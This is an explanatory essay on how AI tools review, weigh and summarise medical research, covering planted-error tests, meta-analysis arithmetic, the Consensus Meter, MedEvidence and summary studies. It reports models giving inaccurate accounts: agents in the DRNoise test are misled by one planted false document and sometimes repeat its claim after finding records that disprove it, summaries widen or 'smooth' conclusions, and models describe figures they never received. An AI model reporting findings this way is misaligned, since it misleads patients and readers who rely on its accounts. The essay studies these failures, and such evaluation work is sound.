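Agreement between raters doesn't show whether they are right, so researchers plant errors in papers to know what raters should find. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a well-known test of this kind, published in 2008. Nine major and five minor errors were added to each of three papers, which were then sent to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ* who didn't know about the errors.

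In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint that extended this test to 15 language models. According to a Polish news report, Geekweek Interia's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*, the models found between 53 and 96 per cent of the planted errors, with Claude Opus 5.5 doing best, while the human reviewers found 27 per cent.

The 2008 papers might have been in the models' training data, so Rust's team made a second set from randomised trials published in 2026, using the same 14 types of error. The top score on this set was 99 per cent. According to a Russian news report, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), two other AI models graded every review against a fixed answer key and were not told who had written it.

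The human figure is for one reviewer, while journals usually ask two or three. If each independently had a 27 per cent chance of spotting any given error, three reviewers would catch about 61 per cent, still well below the best model's rate. The more serious limitation is that a detection rate doesn't count false alarms, so a model that criticised everything would be credited with finding every planted error.

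In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four current models review 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. In 75.6 per cent of the reviews, the model recommended major revision or rejection, although every article had already passed peer review. One model did so for all 200 articles, and another for only 17.5 per cent. When Hamroun planted a single flaw in each article, the models found it in 17.0 to 60.5 per cent of the articles.

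The two tests used different models and different kinds of errors, and either may explain some of the gap. Rust's team used standard faults in clinical trials that appear on every checklist, such as a broken randomisation procedure. Hamroun's test used one flaw per paper, specific to the paper's field. If the difference in errors is the reason, the very high scores apply to ordinary clinical trials and may not carry over to a study of soil chemistry or school reform.

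Checkers are harder to test on natural errors than on planted ones because nobody has a full list of the natural errors. The peer-review newsletter Scalene describes a checker that reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per published AI paper. Humans judged 83 per cent of a sample of these to be real mistakes, but the checker found only 60 per cent of the errors that its developers had planted.

Asking several models to check a study helps less than one might expect. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) had up to eight models review 1,404 conference submissions. Together, the eight models still missed 33 to 47 per cent of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid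 experts on every measure they could construct. Both findings can be true, because an AI review can be better overall and still miss weaknesses that a human would catch.

### Asking for flaws and asking for an answer

People who type a health question into an AI tool usually ask whether a treatment works rather than asking for a review of the studies. MedEvidence, a benchmark built from Cochrane reviews, found that models given this kind of question were not sceptical enough of weak studies. Differences between the two tasks could explain why this finding seems to conflict with a detection rate of 96 per cent.

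A model asked to review a study will go through its methods, because a reviewer's task is to criticise, but a model asked for a conclusion can write a fluent one from the results alone. The request doesn't tell it to check how the researchers allocated the patients. A search tool may also give the model dozens of studies at once, whereas each model in the tests of error detection read one manuscript at a time. Many of those studies may be available only as abstracts, which seldom explain who could see the next patient's group assignment or what happened to the people who dropped out.

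Spotting a flaw is also different from deciding how much it matters. Hamroun's harshest model recommended major revision or rejection for every article, so a reader couldn't have used its recommendations to decide which articles to trust more. To weigh studies, a model has to rate some as worse than others and adjust its conclusion accordingly.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Rust's team and Hamroun tested models on reviewing papers, while MedEvidence tested them on drawing conclusions, and the papers and models differed. To test the explanation directly, researchers could plant flaws in a set of trial reports, ask the same model to review them in one session and answer a question from them in another, and check whether the flaws it named in its review affected its answer. Until someone does this, asking a tool to appraise each study before it answers is a sensible precaution,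 but its benefit is unknown.

### Retracted papers, preprints and weak journals

Journals retract papers that turn out to be unreliable because of error or fraud. Retracted papers usually stay online with a notice. A model may have learned a paper's contents before the retraction, and a search index may hold a copy without the notice.

AI tools have a poor record of flagging unreliable studies. Thelwall and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted or otherwise problematic articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or other problems. *MIT Technology Review* (2025) tested tools that do search for sources, using questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2's ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without noting the retractions.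 Consensus then added better retraction data and cited five in a later test. Developers can largely fix this problem, because lists of retractions are public and software can check every citation against them.

Such a check can only catch papers that a journal has acted on. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes a project that audits published trials. The project's first two audits found 139 violations of research integrity, and 26 clinical guidelines, 94 systematic reviews and 514 articles had cited the flawed trials. An AI tool that relies on expert reviews can therefore include the same bad data.

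A preprint is a paper that its authors have posted before peer review, so it makes sense for a tool to label it. A journal's reputation is also a useful filter, especially given the existence of fake papers, because some weak journals publish almost anything for a fee. But the preprint label is only a rough guide to quality. Reviewers who find 27 per cent of planted errors will miss many real ones, so a good preprint can easily be sounder than a poor journal article. Some developers now try to rank preprints directly. Spichak (2026) reports in *Can AI Judge Study Quality?* that researchers were divided over one company's AI-generated list of the top 1 per cent of preprints.

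### What makes a text convincing to a model

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested how models answer contested questions when given web pages that disagree. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Those models are now old, but the finding suggests that a model reviewing studies could give more weight to a small, poor trial whose abstract repeats the wording of the question than to a large, careful one that addresses the question in passing.

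Style may affect how models judge papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers preferred papers written by AI. This preference held across several reviewing models and didn't match human judgements. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), adding a manuscript's figures led models to give slightly higher scores and find fewer errors. The models also described figures they hadn't been given.

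Studies disagree on whether an author's prestige affects how AI models judge research. King and Worthington cite research in which models favoured authors for their institution, seniority or fame, but *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* found that the author's identity made little difference. Consensus ranks papers partly by citations and journal reputation, so even a model that ignores famous names may receive a list that already favours them.

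## Combining studies that disagree

After reviewers have found studies and judged their quality, they have to combine the results into one answer. The simplest method is vote counting, which usually counts a study as a "yes" if its result was statistically significant and as a "no" otherwise. Nettle, in *Why vote-counting is bad*, imagines three studies of ibuprofen for symptoms of depression. One finds a significant benefit and two don't, so the vote is two to one against ibuprofen. Yet all three studies estimate nearly the same benefit, 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The votes differ only because one result passed the threshold for significance.

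### Ten trials of a pill that works

Suppose a pill lowers the risk of catching a cold over a winter from 50 to 40 per cent. Ten teams each give the pill to 100 people and a placebo to another 100. Chance scatters their results around the true difference of 10 percentage points. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that scatter, is about 7 points:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.07

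A trial's z-score is its result divided by its standard error, and a result normally counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. In these trials that takes a difference of 13.7 points. The average result is 10 points, for a z of about 1.43, so each trial has only about a 30 per cent chance of reaching significance, which is called its power. Ten trials will therefore produce about three significant results, and someone who counts votes will conclude that the pill probably doesn't work.

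Averaging the ten trials divides the standard error by √10, to 2.2 points. The expected z is then about 4.5, so the pooled test will detect the benefit 99.5 per cent of the time.

More trials of this size make the vote count worse. With ten trials, the chance that most are significant is 5 per cent. With 20 it is below 2 per cent, and with 50 it is about 0.1 per cent, because adding trials brings the share of significant results closer to 30 per cent. The expected z of the pooled test rises from 4.5 with ten trials to 10 with 50.

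It is a mistake to treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, because a small trial may miss a real one. *The failure of democracy*, a post on the blog Ciencia sin seso, points out that counting significant and non-significant trials doesn't show which of the non-significant ones missed a real effect.

Counting how many trials lean each way works better. About nine in ten trials of this pill would show fewer colds in the pill group. But the count doesn't measure the size of the benefit, and it still gives small trials the same weight as large ones. In the vitamin D review, 28 of 40 trials leaned towards vitamin D. If vitamin D did nothing, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, so the count looks more convincing than the pooled result. The small trials tended to show more benefit, and they made up a larger share of the trials than of the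 participants.

Publication bias can push a vote count the other way. Suppose 100 teams test the cold pill, and journals publish all 30 significant results but only a fifth of the 70 others. Readers then see 44 trials, 68 per cent of them significant, so a vote count favours the pill. That conclusion is right, but only because the journals left out most of the non-significant results. Pooling the published trials doesn't remove the bias. Their average benefit would be about 14 points instead of 10, because the missing trials mostly found smaller effects.

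### Pooling, and when it goes wrong

The usual weight for a study in a meta-analysis is the inverse of its variance, which is the standard error squared, so a trial with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight:

pooled estimate = Σ(y / v) / Σ(1 / v)

standard error of the pooled estimate = √(1 / Σ(1 / v))

Here y is a trial's estimate, v is its variance, and Σ means adding up over all the trials.

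A Cochrane review of cholera vaccines pooled two trials of the vaccine Shanchol, with 168,540 participants in total. Over two years, the vaccinated group's risk of cholera was 0.24 times the placebo group's in one trial and 0.55 times in the other. Reviewers pool such ratios as logarithms, so that halving a risk and doubling it count as equal and opposite changes. The logarithms here are −1.43 and −0.60, with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.15, so the formula gives them weights of about 83 and 44. Their weighted average is −1.14, which converts back to a risk ratio of 0.32, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.38.

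That interval is too narrow. The formula assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect, but these two results are much further apart than would normally happen by chance. The reviewers therefore used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between trials and adds an estimate of that variation to each trial's variance. This made the two weights almost equal and changed the pooled risk ratio to 0.36, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.81. The vaccine still works, but the size of its benefit is far less certain than the first calculation indicated.

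A wider interval doesn't help if the average has no clear meaning. Data Colada's blog series *Meta Analysis* argues that many averages in meta-analyses are meaningless because they include studies that don't validly test the question and combine results that can't be compared. One example it criticises is an average effect of 8.7 per cent for "nudges", small changes in how people are offered a choice. Nudges include both reminder letters and automatic enrolment in a pension, and an average of their effects doesn't show how well either one works.

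Pooling trials also can't remove a bias they share, just as enlarging a biased trial can't remove its bias. When studies are too different or too flawed to average, reviewers should report them separately and explain why.

### The Consensus Meter

The Consensus Meter is a vote count, shown as a coloured bar of "yes", "possibly", "mixed" and "no" papers. It appears when someone asks a yes/no question and the search finds enough relevant papers. A language model labels each paper using whatever text of it is available. In an example from *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries* (Tay, 2025), the question was whether certain personality traits influence career success, and the meter showed 16 papers (94 per cent) as "yes" and one as "mixed". For each label, users can also see the papers' average age, citation count and journal ranking, and how many are "tier one" studies, such as randomised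 trials.

The labels depend on how well the question is worded. A library guide, St. Thomas Libraries' *Introducing Consensus* (2025), uses the sample question "Are antidepressants more effective than placebo or psychotherapy?", which contains two comparisons. If a trial found that antidepressants beat a placebo but did no better than psychotherapy, a model could reasonably label the trial "yes", "mixed" or "no".

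Even with a clear question and accurate labels, the meter has the weaknesses of any vote count, such as giving small studies the same vote as large ones and ignoring publication bias. In his longer review of Consensus, Tay also objects that a tiny effect counts as much as a large one, and that the papers in one bar may be answering slightly different questions. Nobody has appraised the studies properly, and it isn't clear what "possibly" and "mixed" mean, since the model chose those labels, not the researchers. The meter can also count the same data twice if the search returns both a trial and a meta-analysis that includes it. Yet a meta-analysis of 40 trials gets only one vote.

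Since 2022, Consensus has indicated the quality of papers with labels based on a journal ranking by SciScore (2022), a company that scores journals on criteria such as blinding and randomisation. Papers from the top half of journals are labelled "rigorous", and those from the top tenth are labelled "very rigorous". As Tay points out, the best journals also publish weak studies and some that they later retract, so a label based on the journal is a poor substitute for checking the paper.

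The founders of Consensus partly defended their approach at a publishing conference in May 2025. In the talk, Olsen (2025, *How Researchers Are Embracing AI Search*) reported that 45 per cent of searches led someone to open a paper's page or full text, compared with under 1 per cent for general chatbots. His co-founder, Christian Salem, added that users can examine the quality of the research behind each position. Someone who does this carefully may well notice that a count is misleading. By Olsen's figure, though, more than half of searches end without anyone opening a paper, and a person who opens one still has to work out how much weight to give it against the other sixteen.

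According to a guide from TMC Library, the company also says its design allows only one kind of hallucination, which is misreading a real paper. But a count can mislead even when the model reads every paper correctly. In the cold pill example, the model could correctly label all ten trials by their statistical significance, and the meter would still show 70 per cent "no" for a pill that works.

The search agents that Consensus introduced in October 2025 also make more use of full text, according to the UBC Wiki. These changes may improve the choice of papers and the accuracy of the labels. They don't change how the meter adds up the labels, and Clarkson University's *Consensus Tips* (July 2026) still describes the same four-part display. OpenEvidence (2026), a rival tool for doctors, announced a feature called EvidenceGrade, which grades the quality of the evidence cited in each answer and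 displays the result. This gives doctors some of the information that a vote count leaves out, but they still need to know whether the answer gave the better studies more weight.

The meter can still be useful as a first look at a topic, which is how Tay recommends using it. The details behind the bar are often more informative than the bar. In Tay's example about chess lessons, the stronger study designs were mostly on the negative side. In other cases, the "no" papers may be newer than the "yes" papers, which could mean that later research overturned the earlier findings. Readers who see a split on the meter also have reason to be suspicious if the paragraph next to it presents only one side.

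### Models given the same studies as the experts

A model that answers in prose may also be counting votes. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 25 models the studies behind expert reviews and checked whether the models reached the same conclusions. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The models could also answer "uncertain effect", meaning the reviewers had analysed the data but couldn't reach a conclusion, or "insufficient data", meaning there was too little to analyse.

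The models received the full text of each study where it was free to reuse and the abstract otherwise, so they didn't have to search. Polzak and colleagues kept a question only if studies with usable figures carried at least 75 per cent of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. A wrong answer therefore usually points to a problem with reading, judging or combining the studies.

DeepSeek V3 did best, answering 62.4 per cent of questions correctly, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4 per cent. Picking one of the five answers at random would give 20 per cent. DeepSeek V3 scored 32.4 per cent from memory, so access to the studies helped a lot. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were not consistently better than others. Extra medical training didn't help, and accuracy mostly fell as the studies got longer.

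For comparison, three clinicians each answered 20 of the questions using the same material. They took about ten minutes per question and averaged 71.7 per cent, with individual scores from 65 to 75 per cent. Their average was nine points above the best model's score, but a single answer moves a clinician's score by five points. The clinicians agreed with one another only moderately (kappa of 0.43). These results suggest that the task is hard for anyone in a hurry, but the sample is too small to show reliably how far the models were behind.

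The models were more accurate when the Cochrane reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain, and when more of the studies individually pointed to the right answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92 per cent of the time when all the studies did so and 41 per cent of the time when none did. To measure this agreement, the researchers had DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time, and clinicians agreed with its classifications in 74 per cent of the cases they checked. This method makes DeepSeek V3 look better in the 92 per cent figure, which covers questions where it had already read every study correctly on its own. But the other models showed the same pattern, so readers get the least reliable answers on contested claims.

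A review can reach a conclusion that none of its studies supports, as the cold pill example shows, and MedEvidence includes a real case. Three trials compared continuous chest compressions with compressions paused for rescue breaths when untrained bystanders gave CPR. None found a significant difference in how many patients survived to leave hospital. A model answered "no difference" because survival was similar in all three trials, in effect counting each as a vote for "no". The Cochrane reviewers pooled the trials and found that survival was higher with continuous compressions (risk ratio 1.21, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46).

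DeepSeek R1 made a related mistake with two trials of donepezil, a dementia drug, in people with multiple sclerosis. In one trial, doctors saw significantly more improvement in patients' thinking with the drug than with a placebo (p = 0.036). The other trial also favored the drug, but not significantly (p = 0.097). The model called these results conflicting and answered "uncertain effect", but the second trial strengthens the evidence that the drug helps. Combining the two with equal weight gives a p-value of about 0.008, and the reviewers' own meta-analysis also found a significant benefit.

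Models could also be too confident. Two trials compared starting HIV treatment early with starting later in patients who also had cryptococcosis, a fungal infection. The outcome was IRIS, an inflammatory reaction that can occur as the immune system recovers. One trial found no significant difference and the other found a significantly higher risk with early treatment, so a model answered "higher". The reviewers answered "uncertain" because there were very few cases and the confidence intervals were wide. The diagnosis can also be subjective, and in one trial the people making it knew which treatment each patient had received.

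Models were most likely to be wrong when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", which even the better models tended to confuse with "no difference". GPT-4.1 did so on a question about how much fluid to give patients during surgery. In one trial, major complications affected 5 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of the other, and in another trial 2 and 8 per cent, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The model concluded that the complication rates were the same, whereas the reviewers considered the evidence too poor to tell. A patient who reads that "studies consistently found no significant difference" may think two treatments are equally safe when nobody knows which is safer.

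Some of the models' errors did not come from combining studies, since no model reached 60 per cent on questions that depended on a single study. On one such question, DeepSeek R1 relied on a trial that the reviewers had set aside because it had only 12 patients, and reported that the drug doxepin reduces fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease.

The scoring makes other errors look more serious than they are. The researchers counted "lower" as the correct answer whether the reviewers had written that a treatment reduces a risk or only that it may reduce it. A model that answered "uncertain effect" when the reviewers had written "may reduce" got no credit, although its reader wouldn't have been badly misled.

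Polzak and colleagues also tried a more careful prompt, which told the models to summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence before answering. The models still did worse on low-certainty evidence, and DeepSeek V3's performance dropped by nearly 20 per cent. However, the prompt's grading scale was based mainly on study type, so a randomised trial could get a high grade even if the people judging the outcome knew who had received which treatment. A prompt that asked about specific flaws might work better.

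MedEvidence tested models from 2024 and 2025. Several stronger generations have appeared since, so current tools would probably score higher on the same studies.

### One false document

Newer models have trouble with a related task, in which an agent searches for evidence and one of the documents it finds is wrong. *DRNoise* (2026) tested agents on 100 tasks using invented business records. In one task, agents had to identify which supplier held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record gave the answer, but an agent could work it out by combining certificates with delivery logs, and a second set of records led to the same supplier. Without changing anything else, the researchers then added one ordinary-looking document, a short review in a trade publication that named a different supplier as meeting both conditions.

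| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that could do the original tasks. It fell less for Qwen3-32B only because that model had few correct answers to begin with. The agents let one document outweigh all the others, which is the opposite of vote counting.

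Search records for GPT-5.4 help explain why. In every run with the false document, the agent also found at least one true record, but it tended to stop searching once it had found a sentence that answered the question. It made 4.5 searches on average, compared with 7.1 without the false document, and found all the records it needed in only 16 of 100 tasks, down from 45.

A simple model in *DRNoise* shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose an agent needs m more steps to disprove a false claim and has a probability s of stopping before each one. If it always answers correctly once it has the disproof, its chance of giving the false answer is

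1 − (1 − s)^m

With five steps and a 20 per cent chance of stopping before each, the agent gives the false answer 67 per cent of the time. Allowing it more searches makes no difference, because it stops before using them. But stopping early isn't the whole explanation, because in two of the closely examined runs the agent repeated the claim after finding records that disproved it.

In the single set of runs used for these tests, GPT-5.4 got 12 of 100 tasks right with the false document present. A general instruction to verify its evidence raised this to 28. Two more specific instructions, which told the agent to distinguish summaries from the underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64. But these effectively warn the agent about the particular trap, and a person asking an ordinary question wouldn't know to give that warning.

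GPT-5.4 often accepted the false claim even when its apparent source was weak. Of the tasks it had previously got right, it switched to the false answer in 84 per cent when the claim was attributed to a trade publication, 83 per cent when it was attributed to an official audit report, and 54 per cent when it was attributed to an anonymous forum post with hedged wording.

Scientific literature is easier for agents than these tasks in one respect, because most papers state their conclusions in the abstract, whereas in *DRNoise* only the false document answered the question directly. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the right answer, GPT-5.4 got 63 tasks right instead of 12. The results are most relevant to claims where the truth has to be pieced together from several trials, but a press release or an outdated review, both of which are common, states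 a conclusion directly.

The agent did far better when it didn't have to search. Given all the records at once, GPT-5.4 answered all 100 tasks correctly, and it still got 91 right when the records included the false document. Someone who already has the main studies on a question may get a better answer by uploading them than by having an agent search for them. But uploading the studies won't make a model sceptical of weak ones, since the models in MedEvidence lacked that scepticism even though they were given all their evidence.

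## Summarising a paper without widening its claim

An AI tool can read the right paper, copy every number correctly and still mislead its reader. Suppose a trial reports that among 4,000 adults aged 50 to 70 with high cholesterol, 6 per cent of those who took a statin had a heart attack or stroke within five years, compared with 8 per cent of those who took a placebo. A summary could misstate this finding in three ways without inventing anything.

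| Change | Sentence in the summary | What the reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense to present | "Among adults aged 50 to 70 with high cholesterol, 6 per cent of those who take a statin have a heart attack or stroke within five years, compared with 8 per cent on a placebo." | That this happened in one trial |
| Quantity to generic | "Statins reduce heart attacks and strokes." | For whom, by how much and over how long |
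| Description to recommendation | "People with high cholesterol should take statins." | That the trial didn't weigh the benefit against side effects and cost |

A generic is a statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". Clelland and Haigh (2025) explain in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* that a generic can be true despite exceptions, and that people need little evidence to accept one. In the made-up trial, the statin prevented a heart attack or stroke in about 2 of every 100 people and made no difference to the other 98. "Statins reduce heart attacks and strokes" is true of that result, but a reader could easily imagine a much larger benefit.

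### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

The main evidence on this problem is *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which looked for these three changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 100 abstracts from medical journals such as *The Lancet*, 100 from general science journals such as *Nature*, and 100 full articles on clinical studies. Two researchers coded a text as "generalised" if its conclusions included at least one generic claim, present-tense result or recommendation, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed (kappa of 0.79 to 0.95).

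Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
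| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The study's best-known figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. It comes from subtracting the 20 abstracts that already had a generalised conclusion from these counts. At worst, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 of the 80 abstracts that had a restricted conclusion. Only 12 of the 100 general science abstracts could be broadened in this way, because the other 88 already had a generalised conclusion.

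Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had 40 generalised conclusions, compared with 20 in the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. ChatGPT-4.5's summaries had 41, which was enough to pass it. The counts also rose from one Claude model to the next, as they did in the GPT series up to ChatGPT-4o and in the LLaMA series.

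The most common change was from a quantified result to a generic claim. With a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo made this change in 51 of 200 summaries, changed past tense to present in 41, and turned description into recommendation in 5. In one case, an abstract reported that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide an "effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, leaving out the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index.

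Some summaries changed claims in ways the coding could not record. One abstract reported that among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the new wording also presents an association as a cause.

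Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts summarise research for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 30 per cent of the human summaries had a generalised conclusion, for example, those odds would mean that 68 per cent of the models' summaries did, which is a little over twice the share rather than five times. They also note that university press offices, which have more reason to hype research, might do worse than *Journal Watch*.

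When the request told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a plain request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively compare the effect to people who can't help thinking of a pink elephant when told not to. They tried only one wording, though, and according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, one outside expert thought a deeper analysis of prompts might have clarified the results.

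Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, made a larger difference. At a temperature of 0, the least random setting, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 per cent lower than at 0.7. Most people can't use this remedy because many chat apps don't let them change the temperature.

### Models from 2026

Those ten models are now several generations old, and the closest tests of newer ones use different tasks. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies long reports in which one conclusion may draw on many documents. It calls a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the cited documents as a whole justify only a weaker or narrower one. To measure this, one AI agent collects passages that support the conclusion and another looks for passages that limit or contradict it. A model then compares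 the conclusion with both sets and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

A score of 3 or more means that the conclusion is materially misleading. On the largest of four sets of questions, the share of conclusions with such a score was 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, because a person who rescored a sample gave a 3 or more to only 62 per cent of the conclusions that the scoring model had scored that way. Claude's lead from 2025 had disappeared, so a model family's reputation for careful summaries may not carry over to a new generation or a different task.

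Some of the smoothed conclusions left out the conditions of an experiment, and others combined findings that nobody had tested together. One report concluded that combining three techniques, each of which can make an AI model cheaper to run, would keep a very large model fast, although none of its sources had tried the combination.

Human writers still seem to have an advantage on ordinary summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of documents, one of them science news. On five-point scales, raters scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. The models also attached fewer modifiers to their nouns. In a dense paper, modifiers often limit a finding,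 as in "adults *with obesity*" or "*a weekly 1.5 mg dose of* dulaglutide". Liu and colleagues didn't check whether the missing modifiers limited a claim.

### What a generic means to different readers

A broad sentence does less harm if readers interpret it narrowly. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues tested whether they do. They recruited 192 laypeople, defined as people without a postgraduate degree, and 240 people with one, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. They also ran 50 separate chats with each of two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Both groups and the chatbots rated conclusions from psychology and medicine, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or hedged with "might" or "the study suggests".

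Conclusions were rated on two five-point scales, one for how widely they applied, from only the people studied to all people, and one for how credible they were. The table shows how many points other ratings of the generics were from laypeople's, and in which direction.

| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
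| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Laypeople therefore interpreted generics more broadly than researchers in the relevant fields did, and the models' interpretations were broader still. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, though there were only 39 of them. This suggests that a doctorate in engineering may not help someone read a medical claim with appropriate caution.

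The models' high ratings may be justified. DeepSeek often cited related findings to support its ratings, and many trials do support a claim about statins. But ChatGPT-5 also preferred to write in generics. Asked how to report a significant result with a medium-sized effect, it chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 26 of 50 chats, often because this would be easiest for non-experts to understand. Of the people who made a choice, 6 per cent picked that wording and 64 per cent picked "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment".

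Peters and Chin-Yee proposed that developers make their models report results in the past tense. The later study casts doubt on how much this would help the public. When a conclusion was changed from a generic to the past tense, psychologists' ratings of how widely it applied fell by about half a point more than laypeople's did. Almost all the laypeople had a bachelor's degree, so the results may not hold for people with less education.

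### Whether a summary should broaden

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that summaries are partly meant to broaden a paper's claims. Readers want to know what a finding means, and abstracts are unusually cautious texts to compare summaries with. Peters and Chin-Yee's coding also couldn't distinguish a reasonable step beyond the abstract from an exaggeration. If a model summarised another successful statin trial as "statins reduce heart attacks", the sentence would count as an overgeneralisation even though decades of research support it. Grawitch also tried the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The broadening didn't reliably appear, but one paper is too few to show that newer models have improved.

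Scientists broaden their findings too. Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue in *Generalization bias in science* that researchers often do so automatically, without noticing that they lack the evidence. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that in 52.5 per cent of papers evaluating AI models, the abstract draws conclusions about AI in general from the particular models tested. Even a faithful summary of such an abstract would repeat the overgeneralisation.

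Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generics can be useful and that the public wants to know what results mean today. They reply that someone who asks for a summary of a text should get that text's claims. This is a good reply for non-specialists, because they can't tell whether a broad sentence rests on decades of research or on one trial of 200 people. Authors' own exaggerations don't excuse a model's either, since the reader may get the model's added to theirs.

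Abstracts may also be less cautious than Grawitch assumes. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly each section of papers in eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, the abstract was more confident than the discussion, which was the least confident section. In the other two, from the humanities and social sciences, the sections were similar. A summary that goes further than the abstract may therefore exaggerate a claim that the abstract already states more strongly than the paper's fuller discussion does.

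The 73 per cent in Peters and Chin-Yee's study is how often the wording became broader. Grawitch is right that this is not a rate of false statements, because we don't know how many of those changes the evidence failed to justify. Singha Roy and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each conclusion with the evidence in the cited documents, and they still found smoothing in every system they tested.

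### Why models drop qualifiers

One proposed cause is the training text. If scientists write in generics, a model trained on their papers may do the same. The 2025 study did not test this by changing the training text, and imitation may not be the whole explanation. *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts* (Fomsgaard, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that argumentative essays by models were more generic than essays by people. The training text may also be changing. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words became 22.8 per cent less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models arrived, which is consistent with researchers using models that remove hedges. Future models could learn from those abstracts.

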